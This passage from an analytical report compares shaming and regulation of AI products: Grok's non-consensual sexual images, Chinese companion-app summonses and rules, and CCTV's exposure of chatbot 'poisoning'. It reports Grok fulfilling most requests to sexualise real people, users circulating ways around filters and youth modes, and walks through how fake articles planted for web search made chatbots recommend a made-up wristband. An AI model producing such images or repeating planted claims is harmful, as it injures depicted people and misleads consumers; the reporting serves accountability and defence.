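| Public replies on X | Image tools for subscribers only, 9 January | Ofcom's deadline, Starmer's condemnation | Subscribers could still undress people |
| Public replies on X | No editing of real people into revealing clothes, 14 January | Ofcom's investigation, blocks in Asia, California's investigation | Reuters found a large improvement |
| Private chatbot | Limits where the images were illegal, announced 14 January | The same | Fulfilled 29 of 43 requests in late January |
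| Standalone app and website | Not covered by the 9 January restriction | Ofcom could not investigate image creation there | Wired found dozens of deepfakes on the website in June |

Reuters did not report separate results for the private chatbot on X and the standalone app, so its figures cannot show whether one was safer than the other.

The limits by country are harder to assess. X did not list the countries where they applied, and creating such images did not become a crime in the UK until 6 February. At least one London reporter obtained sexualised pictures of a colleague during Reuters' tests. Reuters did not publish separate success rates for the US and the UK, so it is unclear whether the limits reduced the number of images made in Britain.

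The pattern fits the cost model if reputational loss depends on how visible the fault is. Journalists and politicians could use any image the public account posted as evidence, but an image in a private chat became evidence only if the user shared it or a reporter ran a test. Blocking the public images therefore removed most of the embarrassment, while restricting the private chatbot would have made it less attractive to users who wanted few limits. xAI had already used permissiveness as a selling point by advertising a "spicy" mode for Grok's video generator.

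X may have minded the publicity less than most companies would. Vergnolle cites a March 2026 report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If their suspicion is right, R in the cost model was small or even negative for X, as it was for the investment banks whose misconduct attracted clients.

In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician on Grok's website, according to *Clubic's* article *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberging des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). xAI was therefore still hosting such images five months after its promises. Some of them may have predated the restrictions, so Wired's check does not measure how easily users could make new ones. Guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating publicly.

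Ofcom is better placed to test durability. According to Digital Policy Alert, it announced on 17 February that it would audit X and Grok on X in February and March, with its researchers using their own accounts and devices. Such an audit could cover the public account and the private chatbot on X separately, several weeks after the scandal had peaked. By October, Ofcom had still not issued any provisional findings about Grok.

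### Investigations without a decision

Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as open. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before making a final decision. After nine months, it had not issued a provisional notice. In February, Ofcom said that such investigations typically take months because a decision must be fair and robust enough to stand.

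Ofcom's investigation had nevertheless already led X to fix a fault that sometimes let accounts which had not proved their age reach pornography X was supposed to hide from them. Ofcom found the fault by using its formal powers to demand information, and X fixed it immediately when Ofcom raised it, without a public campaign. Journalists might never have found it, because it arose only in specific conditions and had little to do with the reports about Grok.

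After that fix, Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken them. It kept the part about illegal content, which includes intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The narrower case should finish sooner. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission responded to X's new limits by promising to "carefully assess these changes", and opened its own investigation 12 days later. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the investigation would determine whether X had treated Europeans' rights as "collateral damage of its service". Belga News Agency reported in *European Commission investigates Grok over sexual AI images* that the Commission could impose temporary measures if X failed to adapt. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still treated the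 outcome as undecided.

An earlier investigation of X, which took two years, suggests how long the Commission may take over Grok. It ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine for other breaches of the Digital Services Act, including misleading blue checkmarks. X challenged the fine in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the challenge. The Commission has to expect similar opposition to any penalty over Grok, which gives it a reason to prepare the case thoroughly but also makes a penalty politically harder to impose.

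Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law before either Ofcom or the Commission had reached a finding. *The Canadian Press* reported this on 11 June, five months after the scandal (*Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026). The case shows that a regulator could reach a conclusion about Grok under a general privacy law, without a rule written for deepfakes. It does not prove that the European regulators were slow, because they were considering different questions.

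According to Clubic, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. The figure is unusual evidence of the size of L in the cost model, but it estimates total exposure rather than a monthly cost, and it combines the risks from regulators and private lawsuits. The private chatbot's results in January show that the legal threat had not yet been enough to make its safeguards work.

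### New offences and the EU ban

The scandal had a clearer effect on legislation than on enforcement. In the UK, the offence of creating an intimate image without consent, or requesting its creation, took effect 25 days after Kendall's promise to Parliament. Lawmakers had already approved the offence, so the scandal determined its timing more than its content. The government had also announced plans in December 2025 to ban nudification tools, which digitally undress people in photographs. According to Ofcom, Kendall had told a parliamentary committee on 3 December, before the images spread, that the government would look at regulating chatbots.

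By the autumn, platforms in the UK faced stricter rules on removing such images. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that newly enacted rules in the UK and the US require removal within 48 hours. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. These measures apply to many platforms, including some that did not feature in the Grok scandal.

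The EU had no comparable offence due to take effect. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments to the EU's AI Act that would mainly simplify and delay existing duties. The proposal contained no ban on nudification, according to Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban in March 2026, two months after the scandal. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) calls it the "Grok amendment". Negotiators agreed on a text in May, and the ban applied from 2 December.

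The EU ban took effect less than 11 months after Ofcom first contacted X, while the AI Act's original prohibitions took almost four years from proposal to application. This comparison exaggerates the scandal's effect because legislators could add the new ban to a bill already under negotiation, which governments wanted to pass quickly because it delayed other duties. But the ban is hard to explain without Grok, since it was absent from the November proposal and appeared in both March versions.

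The AI Act prohibits placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it to make realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person engaged in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the full wording, which also covers video and audio. The Act also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

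Almost any image generator could make such a picture if a user found a way around its safeguards, so legislators had to distinguish careless developers from those whose safeguards occasionally fail. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's account of its March position, describes an exemption for systems with effective safety measures. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes the agreed version as covering systems made to produce these images and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them. The second category could include a general chatbot like Grok. The refusals by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama would help a regulator show what measures are reasonable.

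The ban may still miss many of the pictures that caused the scandal, because a person in a bikini is not necessarily showing intimate parts. Cuatrecasas adds that altering an existing picture does not count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. If regulators interpret these words narrowly, the ban would not cover much of what Reuters obtained from Grok. X's own promise of 14 January was broader, since it covered bikinis. UK law also counts a person shown in underwear or see-through clothing as being in an intimate state. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on 2 December and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, so the ban's scope is not yet settled.

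X's restriction on bikini pictures in the EU may therefore still depend mainly on publicity and the Digital Services Act. For more explicit pictures, the ban adds a penalty that will remain after public attention fades. Shaming quickly led to a partial change in the product, but it affected the law more. Developers that never appeared in the news must now meet the same requirement as X.

### The smaller sites

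X was a sensible target in January because its public account had made undressing people easy for a huge audience, but most of the wider harm comes from little-known sites. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and related material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament.

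These figures cover very different degrees of exposure. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Twenty-two members had their portrait or biography shown on pages beside a link to a nudification tool. Others appeared only in old search records, some of which may never have led to an image. The study therefore shows an organised supply of tools and pages aimed at named women, mostly on small and often offshore sites, but not that one in six women had a deepfake online.

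Operators of AI nudification sites resemble van Erp's unshamable companies, since their customers come for the very feature that critics condemn. Ofcom had more success with formal penalties. By January 2026 it had fined one such site for inadequate age checks, although the fine was for letting children see pornography, not for undressing people.

The EU ban had little visible effect on these sites at first. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 2 December. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did the research for Green members of the European Parliament, who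 want stricter enforcement, but anyone could repeat the test by visiting the sites.

A check on the first day is weak evidence of how well the ban will eventually work, but the operators had known about the ban for months, and most had evidently decided to wait. Some governments were not ready either. The Brussels Times reported that, according to 81 members of the European Parliament, Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban. The Belgian parliament had not yet set a date to vote on the necessary law.

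The Commission put pressure on better-known companies instead. On the day the ban began, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps. Its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, describes app stores as often the main way people reach these apps. These companies have reputations to protect and legal duties under the Digital Services Act, so they are more likely to respond than an anonymous operator. Removing an app from a store does not take down a nudification website, though, and Shultz and colleagues want similar duties for the payment providers, hosts and domain registrars that keep the sites running.

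## Companion apps summoned by regulators in China

AI companion apps let people chat with a character that plays a lover, friend or relative. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator publicly summoned the operator of one of them, Zhumengdao, over sexual content that reached minors. At that time, regulators put pressure on these companies through publicity backed by more general law. National measures written specifically for companion services took effect 13 months after the summons.

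### How a summons works

Summonses to internet companies usually come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, or one of its local offices, and go to the company's legal representative or another senior manager. The CAC formalized the procedure in its 2015 *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services*, which applied only to online news. Article 56 of the Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016, let authorities summon any network operator whose service posed a serious security risk and required the operator to remove the risk.

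A separate regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, required developers to moderate what their models produced, so obscene conversations already broke the rules when Shanghai acted. No rule yet stopped an app from offering a virtual boyfriend to a 14-year-old.

The regulator chooses whether to publicise a summons. On 28 April 2026 the CAC named three ByteDance products whose operators it had summoned for failing to label AI-generated content. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) describes one of them, Catbox (Maoxiang in Chinese), as an app for creating virtual characters and chatting with them. *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law and said it had ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised those responsible, but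 gave no details, including how severe the penalties were.

A summoned company must correct the fault and accept further inspection. If it doesn't, regulators can impose formal penalties or have the app removed from stores. The summons is therefore the kind of intermediate sanction that Yadin recommends.

### Glow, Zhumengdao and Xingye

The first well-known withdrawal of a Chinese companion app happened without a publicised summons. MiniMax, an AI developer based in Shanghai, removed its app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. The product manager told Chinese media that 80 per cent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they created. MiniMax may have feared the regulator, but it published nothing that shows how much this influenced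 its decision.

After Glow's removal, MiniMax went on to run a similar app, called Xingye in China and Talkie abroad. Xingye had 6.64 million monthly users in December 2024, the most of any Chinese social AI app, according to an article from the newspaper *21st Century Business Herald* reproduced in the OECD's *AI Companion Apps Face Regulatory Crackdown and User Backlash*. ByteDance's Maoxiang came second with 5.37 million.

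Zhumengdao (Dreamland AI in English) was smaller than either. On 19 June 2025, the Shanghai regulator summoned its operator and ordered it to fix its content moderation immediately and supervise AI-generated conversations more closely (MLex, *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures*, 2025).

Regulators summoned Zhumengdao during a national campaign against the misuse of AI. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that Shanghai platforms had already taken down about 2,700 AI agents, a term that in China includes user-made chat characters. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) gives the national total a day after the summons. Regulators dealt with most of these products in bulk, and Zhumengdao was one of the few companion apps named in the news.

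By November 2025 Zhumengdao and Maoxiang had tightened their youth modes, the restricted versions of their apps for minors. Xingye raised the age of all its characters to at least 25. It also removed many characters and accounts that month. Some users who had spent money and months on a virtual boyfriend described the loss online as a break-up. Xingye blamed users who had broken its community rules and maliciously altered characters. Other users shared "armour-breaking" phrases that got past the new filters.

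These changes could be spillover from the summons, but the campaign was pressing every app at once, so nobody can tell how much the naming of Zhumengdao contributed. A loss of users isn't good evidence that the restrictions worked either. Caixin Global's *China’s AI Companions Struggle to Turn Intimacy Into Industry* (2025) reports that Xingye and Maoxiang each lost more than 12 per cent of their monthly users in the year to June 2025, so the decline had begun before most of the restrictions.

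Xingye's age rule was also poorly aimed. It stopped users from flirting with a 16-year-old character but let a 14-year-old user flirt with a 25-year-old character. The youth modes addressed the problem more directly, but they had a bad record. As early as 2021, the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (新民晚报, 2021) called the youth modes of several video and social platforms almost useless. Teenagers thought the content was childish, and guides to switching the mode off were easy to find.

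### The newspaper test of May 2026

Between late April and early May 2026, about ten months after the summons, reporters from *Southern Metropolis Daily* (南方都市报), a Guangzhou newspaper, tested several companion apps, naming Zhumengdao, EchoMe and Miaowu Xiaoshouji (roughly "Meow Phone"). The paper published the results in May as an investigation into disorder among virtual companions, and returned to them in July in *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026).

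They used the apps as an ordinary customer would. They tried to get past the youth mode, looked through the characters on offer, chatted with some of them and noted when an app asked for money. They found that a user could skip the youth mode with one tap. Many of the ready-made characters were half-dressed women, and the chats contained sexual innuendo. The original headline also mentioned storylines about violence and about being a married man's mistress. When middle school came up in one chat, the character replied that it was never too early to start dating. Some apps charged users to unlock intimate scenes.

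The newspaper's follow-up articles pool these findings across the apps and give no number of conversations or failure rate, so it is hard to tell which faults were Zhumengdao's or whether its chats had improved since 2025. Repeating the test would also require the original prompts. The most reliable finding is that the youth mode was easy to skip, because anyone with a phone could check it.

Nobody published a similar test of Zhumengdao in the summer of 2025, just after the summons, so it is unclear whether the company improved its safeguards and then let them slip, or whether they never worked. Either way, the summons did not give the app a lasting reputation for safety, since reporters still thought it worth investigating less than a year later.

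Regulators responded at different speeds. By 28 May the internet regulator in Hangzhou's Yuhang district, where the company behind EchoMe is based, had made the company remove the app from stores. In Shanghai an official told the newspaper on 29 May that the regulator had passed the matter to the department that deals with AI companies. Peng (彭, 2026) adds in *南都AI伴侣乱象调查续* that Zhumengdao had been summoned before over the same kind of content. On 14 July another official gave the newspaper much the same answer as in May, although by then the regulator had announced more guidance for local companion apps.

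Zhumengdao published its promises on 13 July, two days before the national measures took effect. It undertook to:

- limit the hours and length of minors' use and offer them more suitable content;
- get better at recognising minors and hide features that were unsuitable for them;
- restrict spending by minors;
- review characters' names, pictures, personalities and scenes, including existing ones, for vulgar content;
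- label AI-generated content properly and improve its complaints system.

By then Zhumengdao had also begun requiring users who claimed to be over 18 to verify their identity. This change was more concrete than anything reported after the 2025 summons, but it coincided with the new law. *Southern Metropolis Daily* credits its own investigation with pushing the industry to reform. This is plausible for EchoMe, whose local regulator mentioned the newspaper's report when explaining the removal. For Zhumengdao, the approaching deadline explains the timing at least as well.

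### From draft to binding measures

The CAC published draft rules on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises an official commentary by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Li mentioned the lawsuits against Character.AI and Italian penalties against the companion app Replika, so the official case for the rules included scandals abroad.

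Five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through the measures article by article. The measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, study aids or work assistants. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They need a guardian's consent to offer any other such service to a child under 14, and they must try to identify minors and move them to a youth mode.

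Some duties protect adults too. A service must not flatter users so much that they become dependent on it or neglect real relationships. It must also remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and notify a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is in danger.

The final text was milder than the draft in at least one respect. The draft would have banned services that imitate an elderly user's relatives, but the final text requires guidance and risk warnings for the elderly.

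If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a serious fault faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if it has endangered someone's life or health. Xingye and Talkie together had revenue of $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to MiniMax's prospectus, or about $69,000 a day. The highest fine is less than half a day's revenue.

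The legal threat (L in the cost model) comes mainly from the power to stop the business. Regulators can suspend new registrations or order a service to close, and app stores must check that a companion app's provider has filed its safety assessment before they list the app. Under the earlier system, regulators might not notice an app for months. Now the provider must contact the regulator before launch and again when the app reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

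### Why the biggest chatbots withdrew

Tencent removed the character feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba removed theirs from Doubao and Qwen by 15 July, the day the measures took effect. The feature let users of these general chatbots create characters or talk to ones other people had made. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* puts Doubao's monthly users at roughly 345 million in March 2026 and Qwen's at 166 million, though many of them never used the characters.

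The ban on virtual partners covers only minors, so the companies could legally have kept the feature for adults. Doubao attributed the decision to "product function adjustments". Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told *Southern Metropolis Daily* that the platforms could not check every user-made character to see whether a work assistant had become a confidant. She also criticised the measures for not making clear when a company must intervene, since they give no numerical test for dependence.

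Another possible reason, based on the cost model, is that characters were a sideline for Doubao and Qwen, so withdrawing them cost much less than reviewing millions of them. Xingye and Maoxiang offer little else, so their owners had more reason to pay for safeguards or risk weak ones. As a result, the measures removed companions from the general chatbots but left them on the apps built for romance and role-play.

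ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang and gave them until 15 October to save their data. *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (*Beijing Daily* 北京日报, 2026) found people discussing how to move a character's personality to Maoxiang, Xingye or Zhumengdao, and how to get around those apps' limits. Several of the apps advertised to attract these users. Zhumengdao, which the Shanghai regulator had shamed a year earlier, gained potential customers because its larger rivals had gone further than the rule required.

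Much of the harm fell on adults. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and told the Associated Press that she cried for days after losing him. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes users who deleted the apps in protest or urged others to call the authorities. Some had modelled their companions on dead relatives. Minors also lost companions, as the measures intended. Siu, Osawa and Yang write about a 15-year-old in Shanghai who had relied on a Doubao character because she was lonely and dreaded its disappearance. The measures require companies to give notice before closing a service, but don't require them to offer children like her anything in its place.

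### Tests after the measures took effect

| App | Changes made before 15 July 2026 | Position on or after that date |
|---|---|---|
| Xingye | Characters aged 25 or over, mass removals | Youth mode asks for a guardian's details and closes from 22:00 to 6:00 |
| Maoxiang | Stronger youth mode | Youth mode offers only four tutors and study helpers |
| Zhumengdao | Stronger youth mode, later identity checks for adults | Identity checks still in place |
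| EchoMe | Withdrawn from app stores in May | Still absent on 21 July |
| MoMood | Suspended from 21 May, then returned with age checks | Asks adults for a name, an identity number and an emergency contact |
| Meow Phone | No change reported | Identity checks, but many sexualised characters |
| Doubao, Qwen, Yuanbao | Yuanbao's characters removed on 30 June | All user-made characters gone |

*Southern Metropolis Daily* returned to Meow Phone on 15 July. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (Peng, 2026) reports that the app had added identity checks but still offered many characters in underwear or with bare chests, a character who was a 16-year-old girl, and a storyline about dating one's own sister. Identity checks were the easiest change for a regulator to see, and much of what the newspaper had criticised remained.

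*Beijing Daily* also found problems with Xingye as the measures took effect. The notice that a character was AI appeared in small grey type that was almost invisible against the background image. Characters described as brothers, guardians or family members appeared under romance tags, and some had been used in hundreds of thousands of conversations. When a reporter called the hotline for reporting harmful content, a recording said the number was out of service.

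A month later, in August, Shell Finance (贝壳财经), the business service of the *Beijing News*, ran a larger test of eight companion apps (*AI陪伴新规满月*, 2026). On six, a user could dismiss the youth-mode notice and go straight to the adult version. The other two required an identity number but did not check it against the user's face. One girl in her last year of middle school told reporters she had four accounts, three of them in adult mode. When her favourite app began requiring identity numbers, she used her father's, mother's and sister's.

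The reporters also opened the youth mode of an app with more than 400,000 ratings in Apple's store. Its storylines were about studying and making desserts, but when a reporter addressed a character called a "genius inventor" as a lover, she called the reporter "husband". If a child would get the same response, the character is the kind of virtual partner that the measures forbid. The app also suggested three paid extras within 11 exchanges.

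Shell Finance did not name the eight apps, so its results do not show whether Zhumengdao or Xingye had improved since May. It also does not seem to have chosen the apps at random. But it tested the exact duty the measures created, and six failures out of eight are too many to blame on one careless developer. The binding rule had more lasting effects than the summons, in that Doubao's characters did not return and identity checks spread, but it had not yet kept teenagers away from virtual lovers.

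China's national identity system makes a stricter check possible. Face recognition would stop the girl from using her father's number unless he helped her. But millions of adults would then have to give a romance app their faces as well as their names, which would make a leak of their conversations far more damaging.

Some of the remaining supply is outside the measures' reach. *AI软色情 身心硬危害* (2026), a commentary in *Legal Daily* (法治日报), describes how online groups share suggestive AI content and foreign tools that have never registered in China. Latham & Watkins considers the measures unlikely to apply to providers abroad. The commentary also cites official statistics showing that 26.4 per cent of China's 602 million users of generative AI are 19 or younger. That is about 159 million people, so many would be affected if even a small share moved to foreign tools.

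### Child protection or content control

The argument that the summons was meant to protect children rests on its timing. When Shanghai regulators summoned Zhumengdao, the measures were 391 days from taking effect and American companies were only beginning to limit teenagers' chats. Survey data also supports the concern about children. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. A summons also lets a company correct a fault without losing its business, and Wu's argument for informal threats in fast-changing industries fits companion apps well.

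Critics can point to the wording of the rules. An early article of the law behind the summons, reprinted in Lanzhou University's *网络安全法规摘编手册* (2021), also commits the state to spreading "socialist core values" online. The article of the 2026 measures that bans harmful content for minors also bans companions from producing "historical nihilism", a term the Communist Party uses for unwelcome accounts of its past. Zhumengdao's promises of July 2026 also went beyond sexual material and minors' safety to include removing "undesirable subcultures", a phrase that could cover almost anything a regulator dislikes.

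A company in this position can hardly risk asking whether the regulator's objection concerns children or politics. The same office can summon it over either and decides whether to make the meeting public. Zhang's study of antitrust cases found that another Chinese agency used this discretion over publicity to punish firms that resisted. No comparable evidence exists for companion apps, and Zhumengdao may simply have had worse content than its larger rivals. Outsiders cannot check this from a short public notice, but they can test a newspaper's account of what a chatbot said in response to a schoolchild's question.

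Some users suspect another motive: the government wants young women to marry and have children. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that the authorities ban any app that absorbs women so much that they don't give birth. The evidence for this is weak, since the measures still allow adults to have virtual partners, and the companies themselves decided to withdraw the feature from general chatbots. Vague duties and the fear of a summons are enough to explain that decision.

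The measures made the summons more formal but not much more predictable. Article 29 lets the CAC and other authorities summon a provider whenever its service poses "significant safety risks", and lets them decide which risks are significant. Shanghai kept issuing summonses after the measures took effect. In August 2026, its regulator inspected a group of local platforms, including AI services, and summoned the six with the most serious failures to protect minors, according to MLex's *Shanghai summons six platforms in national online child-protection crackdown* (2026).

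## State television and official violation lists in China

Two other kinds of official naming in China are regular enough that companies can expect them. Every 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day, the state broadcaster CCTV airs the 315 Gala, an evening programme about businesses it accuses of cheating customers. The 2026 gala exposed a marketing firm that manipulated chatbots. Several government bodies also frequently publish lists of apps that break privacy law, and these lists have included chatbots.

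### The Apollo-9 wristband

The gala's AI segment was about generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting a client's products into chatbots' answers. Many chatbots search the web before replying and base their answers on the pages they find, so GEO firms publish material for them to find. Some of it is ordinary marketing, but some firms invent reviews, rankings and experts. Chinese media call this "poisoning" the AI, although the model itself stays the same. In an article published by the World Internet Conference (2026), the researcher Yao Jinxin compares the practice to "contaminating the materials it consults".

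An unnamed industry insider showed CCTV's reporters how to get a chatbot to repeat false product claims, according to Huanqiu's transcript, *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*. He bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site, for 39.9 yuan (about $5) according to the blogger aritang. He then invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten articles about it and posted two of them to accounts he had prepared. Two hours later he asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9 by name, and it repeated the false claims and recommended the wristband to older people. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) credits the demonstration to the reporters instead.

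This first test was easy to fail because no genuine page about the product existed to contradict the articles. The second test was harder to fail. Over three days, the program published 11 articles: eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. The insider then asked for a smart health wristband without naming the Apollo-9, and two chatbots put it near the top of their recommendations. CCTV did not say how many chatbots he tried or how many times he asked, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

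Journalists had already exposed the problem. OECD's *AI-Generated Content Embeds Undisclosed Ads and Exposes Personal Data in China* (2025) records investigations of hidden advertising in chatbots' answers four months before the gala. On 6 February 2026, 浙江法治报's *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026) described a journalist who invented a smart cup whose brand name sounds like "all fake" in Chinese. Within hours, several leading chatbots recommended it, with a made-up price. Developers therefore had at least five weeks' public warning, but the same trick still worked for CCTV.

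### Who was named and how others responded

CCTV named the Liqing program and its operator, Lisi Culture Media. It gave only the surnames of managers at three other GEO firms and did not identify the chatbots or the shopping site. Lisi's boss, Li, told the reporter that everyone in the business was poisoning AI and that he could also plant criticism of a client's rivals.

ByteDance and Alibaba responded even though CCTV had not named them. According to Cheng, ByteDance said such systems did not affect its chatbot Doubao, and Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement may be true but does not address the criticism, since the attack changes what a chatbot reads rather than how it reasons. ByteDance's denial is hard to check because viewers did not know which chatbots had failed.

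Some major chatbots began labelling commercial content more clearly and adjusted their recommendations after the broadcast, according to the World Internet Conference, which does not name them either. Such labels are of limited use against invented reviews, because a chatbot that fails to detect a fake review will not label it as advertising.

There is less evidence of a response from shopping platforms. China Media Project, which studies the Chinese press, cites a post-gala Sixth Tone report that Taobao and JD.com openly carried GEO services, priced at 3,600 to 32,800 yuan for three months. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) mentions enforcement and standard-setting by the China Advertising Association and by Xiaohongshu, a social network popular for product reviews.

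The national market regulator promised to investigate and publish the results. *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang Yushuo, 2026) lists the local inspections and investigations that followed within a day. They covered processors of bleached chicken feet, clinics that promised to make teenagers taller and an e-bike company, but not Lisi or any chatbot developer.

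The regulator had legal grounds, although no rule dealt specifically with GEO. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* lists advertising, competition and consumer laws that forbid much of what CCTV showed. Ge (2026) also argues in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* that existing law can cover the practice. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires developers to take care that their output is truthful. Chen and Zhu (2026) argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that developers are not liable for every false page a chatbot cites but cannot excuse themselves by calling their technology neutral.

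Almost seven months after the gala, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO firm 50,000 yuan for mass-producing false rankings, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). Lv's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* reports that one provider charged 3,600 yuan a quarter to promote a client under a single keyword. At that price, 14 such contracts would cover the fine. A manager whom CCTV filmed claimed to have served more than 200 clients in a year.

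Voluntary industry standards for GEO followed. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes them as covering pricing, contracts, manipulation and the measurement of results. Work on the standards began before the scandal, though the scandal may have sped it up. GALA reports that a state research institute had been holding meetings on standards since early 2026 and that participants had proposed rating GEO firms' credibility in the first quarter.

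CCTV chose a real harm, but it should have focused on chatbot developers rather than GEO firms. Lisi sold a cheap program that competitors could easily replace, in a market worth 34.9 billion yuan in 2025 by one research firm's estimate. A chatbot developer decides which pages its product uses as sources, so a better filter at one large developer would protect its users from hundreds of GEO firms. The best argument for not naming the chatbots is that GEO firms did the deceiving, and that naming two chatbots might have sent users to others with the same weakness. CCTV could have avoided the second problem by testing all the leading chatbots and publishing every result.

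### What happened when someone repeated the attack

A day after the gala, some users still received recommendations for the Apollo-9, but most chatbots now said that it did not exist, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers*. Even a chatbot with no new safeguards would have found this correction, because news reports about the hoax had become the main source of information on the Apollo-9.

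A better retest uses a different product. According to aritang, who cites a Chinese technology account, a creator on the video site Bilibili tried the same method with another fake product the day after the broadcast, and the chatbots recommended that one too. This evidence is second-hand, comes from one person, and does not include the number of chatbots or attempts. One day was also hardly enough time to rebuild a search system. Still, the result suggests that the Apollo-9 correction applied only to that product.

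Chen and Zhu warn against judging a correction by a single answer, because chatbots' answers vary. If a chatbot recommended a planted product 30 per cent of the time, a tester who asked once would miss it 70 per cent of the time. A tester who asked five times would still miss it about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). Deleting the original articles is also not enough, because copies on other sites can still reach the chatbot.

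Three months later the trade was still going. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (*Beijing Youth Daily* 北京青年报, 2026) found that the exposure had made it better known. An industry expert told the newspaper that clients had become clearer about wanting to appear in AI answers. GEO firms had mostly changed their vocabulary, and now offered to improve the "accuracy" of what models knew about a brand. In late September, Yicai's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026) still called the poisoning kind of GEO rampant. Neither article measures whether this kind had become more or less common since March.

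Developers did make some broader changes. By June most leading chatbots had strengthened their source notices and risk warnings, according to *Beijing Youth Daily*. An official of the China Advertising Association told the newspaper that DeepSeek now ranked its sources. It put government sites, registered brand sites, reports by authoritative institutions and central state media first, used licensed local and trade media as supporting evidence, and treated unlicensed personal accounts as high-risk. The insider's articles had all appeared on such accounts, so this change addresses the method CCTV showed. *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (寻空, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also said in October that its new search service for developers would filter out GEO manipulation. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to do this even without a scandal, because shopping advice that repeats advertisements is of little use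 to people.

### Kimi and Qingyan on the May 2025 list

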